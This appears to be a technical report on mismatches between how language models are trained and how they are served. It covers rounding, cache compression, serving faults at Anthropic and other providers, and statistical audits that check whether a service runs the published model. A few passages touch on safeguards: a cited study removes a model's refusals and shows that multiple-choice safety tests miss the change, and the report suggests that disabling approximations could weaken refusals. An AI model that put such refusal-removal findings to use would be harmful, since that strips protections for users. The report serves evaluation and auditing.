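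In a direct test, researchers would teach several harmless habits to copies of one model, varying the order and length of training between copies. They would then apply rounding to some copies and random errors of the same size to others. If the latest habit disappeared first even when its margin was as large as the others', recency would matter independently of margin. If margins were equally good predictors of which habits disappeared under rounding and under random errors, the noise account would be enough to explain the losses.

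### Switching the approximation off

A model trained for an approximation could have the opposite problem, behaving well with the approximation on and badly with it off. Suppose a developer runs unlearning through simulated rounding to the nearest 0.1, and a weight moves from 0.234 to 0.251. The rounded weight changes from 0.2 to 0.3, but the full-precision weight changes by only 0.017. If the forgetting depends on the full change of 0.1, the full-precision copy has only about a sixth of the required change.

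This is an inference from the arithmetic, and the studies of refusals above provide little evidence on it. Kaya's study, for instance, does not cover models that developers trained with rounding. The sparse-trained model became much worse at summarising meetings under full attention. Switching an approximation off can therefore harm an ability, and could presumably weaken a refusal as well. The risk is small if the developer publishes only the rounded weights, but larger for approximations that an operator can switch off with a setting, such as bounded replay or a restricted search.

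### Testing the served version

The most reliable safeguard is to run the safety tests on the exact version that users will get, with the same conversion program, serving engine and cache settings. The number of bits and the average loss are not enough to describe that version. If an operator sometimes switches an approximation on or off, for instance under heavy load, each configuration needs its own test.

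Whether a test detects unsafe behaviour also depends on its form. Kharinaev and colleagues tested a version of Llama with its tendency to refuse removed. It scored 73.9 per cent on a multiple-choice safety test, the same as the intact model, because the test measures knowledge about safety. When both models had to write answers, raters judged 58.7 per cent of the altered model's answers safe, compared with 90.6 per cent of the intact model's.

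Evaluators should include harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, or they may mistake a model that refuses too much for a safer one. To test unlearning, they need to ask the rounded model for the text it was meant to forget. To test a compressed cache, they should check each instruction separately, vary the order of the instructions, and repeat the checks at the start of a conversation and after a long one.

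Kadadekar proposes a first check that needs little compute. It measures how much the typical opening phrases of refusals have changed. The check flagged all ten versions with large or borderline hidden losses and cleared 23 of the 45 versions. But he set its weights and threshold on those same versions, so it may do worse on new ones.

Small tests can miss shifts of the size Kaya found. If evaluators give both versions the same n prompts and a share c of the labels changes at random, the standard error of the difference in rates is about √(c / n). When 10 per cent of the labels change, the margin of error is about 6 percentage points with 100 prompts and about 3 with 400. Rare failures need far more prompts. A model that makes no mistakes on 400 independent prompts could still fail on one request in 133, at the 95 per cent confidence level.

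## Failures and differences seen in deployed services

Testing the served version works only if the service runs what its operator believes it runs, and sometimes a software fault makes it run something else. Developers can train a model to cope with a planned approximation, such as a 4-bit cache, but not with a fault they don't know about. The two can be hard to tell apart in a live service, because users see only the answers and the code for an approximation can itself contain a fault.

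### A shortcut that dropped the likeliest token

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three faults that lowered the quality of answers from its Claude models in August and early September 2025. One of them was in an approximation that Anthropic used to choose tokens.

Claude's servers sort the possible next tokens by probability and keep the most likely ones until their probabilities add up to a threshold, typically 0.99 or 0.999. They then draw one of these at random, a method called top-p sampling. An exact sort is slow when a model is spread over tens of chips. On Google's TPU processors, Anthropic therefore used approximate top-k, a faster operation that finds the most probable tokens but may make mistakes among the least likely of them. (Unlike the indexer in sparse attention, this operation picks output tokens and has nothing to learn.)

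Suppose a model is writing code and the candidates for the next token are "return" with a probability of 90 per cent, "yield" with 6 per cent, "raise" with 3 per cent and "print" with 1 per cent. If the operation misses "print", the probability of "return" rises to 90.9 per cent, which hardly matters. If it misses "return", the server picks "yield" 60 per cent of the time instead of 6.

In December 2024, Anthropic's TPU servers occasionally dropped the most probable token at temperature zero, the setting that should always select it. The model computed probabilities in the 16-bit format BF16, but the compiler had converted some operations to 32 bits. Between 0.5 and 1, neighbouring BF16 values are 0.0039 apart, so a probability of 0.603 is rounded to 0.6016. If one operation computes the highest probability as 0.603 and another keeps only tokens with at least that probability, the top token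 is dropped because its rounded probability is too low.

Anthropic added a workaround. On 26 August 2025 it deployed new sampling code that fixed the precision problem, and it removed the workaround, which it believed was no longer needed. But the workaround had also been hiding a fault in approximate top-k, which returned completely wrong results for certain batch sizes and model configurations.

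The fault was hard to diagnose because it depended on which operations ran before and after, and on whether debugging tools were on. Anthropic first saw it in Claude Haiku 3.5 and withdrew the new code from that model on 4 September. User reports about Opus 3 were consistent with the same fault, so Anthropic withdrew the code from that model too on 12 September. Engineers also isolated a short piece of code that gave correct results on CPUs but not on TPUs. During the investigation, they found that exact top-k was no longer prohibitively slow and switched to it.

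### Why Anthropic's tests missed the faults

Anthropic's benchmarks did not show the decline that users reported, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Privacy rules also limited which conversations engineers could read, and two other faults overlapped with the one in top-k. One was a misconfiguration on 25 August that occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers. The other was a routing error that sent some requests for Sonnet 4 to servers set up for texts of a million tokens. Anthropic does not explain why those servers gave worse answers to short requests.

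The routing error affected 0.8 per cent of Sonnet 4 requests when it began on 5 August. After Anthropic changed how it distributed the load, the share reached 16 per cent in the worst hour of 31 August.

A fault that affects 0.8 per cent of requests barely changes an average score. If a model normally solves 80 per cent of a benchmark's problems and fails every problem the fault affects, its score falls by 0.64 points. A tester would need about 30,000 problems for each version to distinguish this drop from chance. Some users saw far more faulty responses, because the system tended to send later messages in a conversation to the same wrong server. Their reports prompted the investigation. Anthropic has since said that it will run quality tests continuously on its production systems, because a test on a separate copy cannot detect a routing error.

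### Reasoning text that products discard

A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps before it answers or uses a tool. In a long agent session, this text normally stays in the history, so the model can later see why it made a change. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes how the company's programming agent lost this text in spring 2026.

On 26 March, Anthropic changed Claude Code to delete older reasoning when a user resumed a session after more than an hour. The cache would have expired by then, so the server would have to process the history again, and a shorter history takes less computation. As in DeepSeek's encoder replay, the operator accepts a loss of state after a pause, but here the loss affects the text the model reads, not the computation.

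Anthropic had meant to delete earlier reasoning once, but a fault repeated the deletion on every later turn of the session, leaving only the latest block of reasoning. Users complained of forgetfulness, repetition and odd tool choices. Each deletion also changed the earlier text, so prefix caching no longer worked for what followed. Anthropic believes this is why some users reached their usage limits sooner than expected.

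The change had passed code reviews, automated tests and use by Anthropic's staff. The fault appeared only in sessions that had been idle, and an unrelated change to the display hid it in most command-line sessions. Engineers took more than a week to find the cause, and they fixed the fault on 10 April.

Two deliberate changes made the effect of the lost reasoning harder to isolate. Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning on 4 March and reversed this on 7 April. On 16 April it added an instruction to keep replies short, then withdrew it four days later after one evaluation showed a 3 per cent drop. Users experienced the combined effects as a single, uneven decline. Anthropic does not report how much the lost reasoning alone lowered the quality of Claude's work.

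MiniMax (2025) measured how dropping reasoning from previous turns affects its model M2, which works best when that reasoning stays in its context.

| Benchmark | Reasoning kept | Reasoning dropped |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 69.4 | 67.2 |
| τ²-Bench | 87 | 64 |
| BrowseComp | 44.0 | 31.4 |
| GAIA | 75.7 | 67.9 |
| xBench | 72.0 | 66.0 |

The loss is smallest on SWE-bench Verified, where the model repairs software, and largest on τ²-Bench, where it uses tools to handle customer requests. A programming agent can reread the files it has changed, which may partly make up for the lost reasoning.

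Many products drop the reasoning text for reasons other than saving money. According to MiniMax, OpenAI's widely used Chat Completion interface can't send reasoning back to the model, and many applications leave it out even when their interface can send it. M2's model card gives the same scores as the "kept" column for SWE-bench Verified, BrowseComp and GAIA, so these published results apply to a set-up that many users didn't have.

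MiniMax does not report how many runs each figure is based on, and it recommends its own service in the same post, but a 23-point gap is unlikely to be due to chance. It is less clear how much of the gap is due to train-deploy mismatch, because dropping the reasoning also removes information that any model could have used. To separate the two effects, MiniMax would need to train a version of M2 with earlier reasoning removed. That version might learn to put its important conclusions into the visible answer.

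### One open model at many companies

When a developer publishes a model's weights, any company can serve them, and the same model can then behave differently from one service to another. Moonshot AI's *K2 Vendor Verifier* measures this for Kimi K2. Moonshot sends 4,000 requests to each service and records when the model calls a tool. It compares those decisions with the ones its own service makes, using the F1 score:

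F1 = 2 × (requests where both call a tool) / (calls by one service + calls by the other).

It also checks whether each call has the required format. These are some of the results for the September 2025 version of K2, which Moonshot tested on 15 November 2025.

| Service or engine | Tool calls | F1 (%) | Valid calls (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moonshot AI | 1,274 | reference | 100 |
| Fireworks | 1,453 | 80 or more | 100 |
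| vLLM | 1,325 | 80 or more | 76.0 |
| SGLang | 1,269 | 80 or more | 73.1 |
| Together | 1,266 | 80 or more | 72.0 |
| Groq | 1,042 | 69.5 | 100 |
| Nebius | 644 | 50.6 | 84.5 |

Even Moonshot's own service gives different results from run to run, because it samples tokens at random. Its F1 score averaged 84 per cent over repeated runs, so Moonshot accepts any score above 80 per cent.

In the one case that somebody has traced in detail, the low figures came from the way vLLM built prompts and parsed tool calls, not from quantisation. vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* describes an early run in which K2 produced only 218 valid tool calls. vLLM was leaving out the marker that opens the assistant's turn, so the model often just continued the user's text. vLLM also converted empty messages into a list, which appeared in the prompt as stray brackets and quotation marks, and its parser rejected calls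 whose identifiers differed slightly from the official format.

After repairs to the prompt template, the number of valid calls rose to 1,007. The F1 score was 83.6 per cent, about the same as when Moonshot's service was compared with itself. In many of the remaining invalid calls, the model tried to use a tool that was not listed in the request. Moonshot's service has a component that prevents this by blocking the tokens for such calls during generation, and vLLM had no equivalent. Several companies had almost the same share of valid calls as the unmodified engines, so they probably lacked this component too.

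No comparable investigation explains the low F1 scores of Groq and Nebius. The results also can't be generalised to a whole company, because they can vary by model. On the same day, all of DeepInfra's calls were valid with this version of K2, but 86.9 per cent were valid with K2 Thinking.

Moonshot AI's later announcement, *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"*, attributes a significant share of odd benchmark results to wrong sampling settings. The company's service now enforces the correct settings and checks that applications send earlier reasoning back. Moonshot has also extended the verifier to six tests, including the AIME mathematics problems, because long answers reveal cache faults and rounding losses that don't show up in short ones. It reports widespread differences between its own service and others, but the announcement gives scores only for its own.

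### Comparing samples of text

Moonshot's check covers tool calls only. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, proposed a test that works with any kind of text and needs no access to the server. An auditor with a trusted copy of the model proceeds as follows:

1. Choose about 25 prompts and draw ten answers to each from the trusted copy and ten from the service, with the same sampling settings.
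2. Take every pair of answers to the same prompt and count the positions at which they have the same token or character.
3. Add the average count for pairs within the trusted sample to the average for pairs within the service's sample, then subtract twice the average for pairs that mix the two.
4. Draw both samples from the trusted copy 1,000 times and repeat the calculation. The share of results at least as large as the observed one is the p-value.

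Suppose the trusted copy answers "a large bank" and "a small bank", while the service answers "one large firm" and "one small firm". The two answers from each source match in two of three word positions. The four mixed pairs, which take one answer from each source, match in one, zero, zero and one positions, an average of 0.5. The statistic is 2 + 2 − 2 × 0.5 = 3. If both sources followed the same distribution, mixed pairs would match about as often as same-source pairs, and the statistic would be close to zero.

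In simulations with a 5 per cent rate of false alarms, the test detected a typical change, such as quantisation or a hidden watermark, 77.4 per cent of the time. Gao and colleagues then tested 31 services for four Llama models in summer 2024, at a cost of less than a dollar per audit, and 11 of them differed from the weights that Meta had published. Only two of the nine companies had disclosed a change that could affect the answers. One of these was Together AI, which mentioned quantisation and yet passed every test. (Liang is a co-founder of Together AI, as the paper discloses.)

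A failed test does not show what changed or whether the change did harm. On a set of programming problems, statistical differences between services correlated only moderately with differences in accuracy. The test may also be less reliable than the simulations suggest. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025), its detection rate for quantised versions of smaller models was always below 20 per cent and usually near 5 per cent, which is the false-alarm rate at the usual threshold. Answer length and temperature do not explain the disagreement, because both studies limited answers to 50 tokens and used the same temperature. According to the 2025 study, copies of the same model also differed greatly, and a different serving engine alone can cause a false result.

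Services that use a cheaper model for only some requests are even harder to detect. If a share ε of the answers comes from another model, the statistic shrinks in proportion to ε². At 10 per cent, it is a hundredth of its value for a full replacement. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) reports better detection of such mixtures. Its test ranks each answer from the service among many answers from the trusted copy. If the models are the same, every rank should be equally common. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) also estimates the share of replaced answers and identifies the replacement from a list of candidates. For agents, *AgentProv* (2026) compares the model's tool choices instead of its text.

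### Replaying the random numbers

An auditor can learn much more from each token if the service reveals its random seed, the number from which it generates its random choices. Many engines choose a token by adding a random number to each token's score and taking the highest total. In *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025), the auditor repeats this with the same random numbers.

Suppose the trusted copy gives tokens A and B scores of 2.0 and 1.6, and the random numbers added to them are 0.10 and 0.45. The totals are 2.10 and 2.05, so the service should output A. If rounding changes the service's scores to 1.9 and 1.65, its totals become 2.00 and 2.10, and it outputs B. The auditor records the gap of 0.05 between the two totals in the trusted copy. A different order of additions can also cause a small gap, so the auditor averages the gaps over many tokens to check whether the service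 departs further from the reference than honest servers do.

With Llama 3.1 8B, this method identified 4-bit weights almost perfectly within 300 tokens. Identifying an 8-bit cache typically took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens. If a service doesn't reveal its seed, the auditor can still send requests at temperature zero, where tokens are chosen without random sampling.

The method depends on what the auditor counts as an honest server. With Qwen3-30B-A3B, the Hugging Face implementation differed from vLLM about as much as an 8-bit cache did, although both implementations ran in 16 bits. Karvonen and colleagues left the Hugging Face implementation out of their main baseline and let users decide whether such a difference is acceptable.

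### Four-bit services with nearly equal scores

Some operators report that approximations cause almost no loss of quality. In *Smaller, faster, safer*, the infrastructure company Cloudflare gives its own figures for GLM-5.2 with 8-bit and with 4-bit weights. GLM-5.2 is an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai.

| Benchmark | 8-bit (%) | 4-bit (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, exact match | 94.39 | 93.56 |
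| ARC-Easy | 86.62 | 86.15 |
| ARC-Challenge | 64.93 | 64.85 |
| MMLU | 86.60 | 86.54 |
| MMLU-Pro | 80.80 | 80.47 |

The largest difference, on GSM8K, is 11 of the test's 1,319 problems and could easily be chance. The weights shrink from 705 to 421 GB, and a single user gets 92 tokens per second instead of 60. Cloudflare compared a 16-bit cache with an 8-bit one for Kimi K2.6. The largest difference was one point on MMLU-Pro, and 92.2 per cent of tool calls were valid with the 16-bit cache, compared with 92.6 per cent with the 8-bit one.

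These figures are good evidence against a large loss on short questions, but none of the benchmarks is a long programming task or a search through a long document, where errors can accumulate more. Cloudflare also uses the 4-bit weights only for decode, because they make prefill slower. In its live service, decode therefore uses 4-bit weights with a cache produced by 8-bit weights, and Cloudflare doesn't say whether it ran the benchmarks that way.

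Umans AI, a small provider, came to the opposite conclusion about the same model. Its *GLM-5.2 NVFP4* describes a four-day public trial in summer 2026 of a version that a third party had converted to 4 bits after training. The 4-bit version's published scores were within about a point of the 8-bit version's on five benchmarks. Volunteers were enthusiastic about the speed at first, but several then reported mistakes and reasoning that broke down. One who had praised the speed went back to the 8-bit version after about three hours of real work, and Umans AI withdrew the 4-bit version.

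The volunteers knew which version they were using, and Umans AI had already told them it was sceptical. The conversion also differed from Cloudflare's, which used 4-bit integers. Baseten, another company that serves GLM-5.2, made its own NVFP4 version and found roughly equal results on a function-calling test. Long sessions may have exposed a weakness that short benchmarks miss, or one conversion may have been worse than the others.

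Umans AI attributes the failure to the lack of quantisation-aware training. As support, it cites Kimi K2.7-Code, which Moonshot trained for 4 bits. That model scored 74.1 per cent on SWE-bench Verified as released and 74.3 per cent after conversion to NVFP4. But both versions are 4-bit, so the comparison shows that switching between 4-bit formats did no measurable harm, but does not show what the training achieved.

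### Confounded causes and unreported cases

Even specialists can confuse faults that overlap in time. Karvonen and colleagues attribute the Thai and Chinese characters in Claude's answers to the sampling fault that dropped likely tokens, but Anthropic traced them to a separate misconfiguration. Outsiders who see only the answers have more difficulty finding the cause, because a wrong prompt template, a wrong temperature and coarse rounding can each make a model call the wrong tool.

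Published incidents are also a selected sample, because an operator can report only the faults it finds and may choose not to publish those. Anthropic found its faults after users complained that the service had got worse. If a fault had been present since a model's release, users would have had no better period to compare with. The number of published incidents therefore cannot show how common faults are, and a company that publishes detailed accounts may look less reliable than one that publishes none. Statistical audits reduce this problem for open models, because outsiders can compare a service with a trusted copy of the model. Without such a copy of a closed model, they can test whether the service has changed over time but not whether it initially matched the developer's reference.

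Operators could separate the causes by experiment. A company could switch on a single approximation for a random half of its users' sessions, without telling users which half. Any lasting difference in complaints or completed tasks would then be due to that approximation. Cloudflare already runs both precisions of GLM-5.2, and Umans AI had volunteers with real work to do, but neither reports such an experiment.
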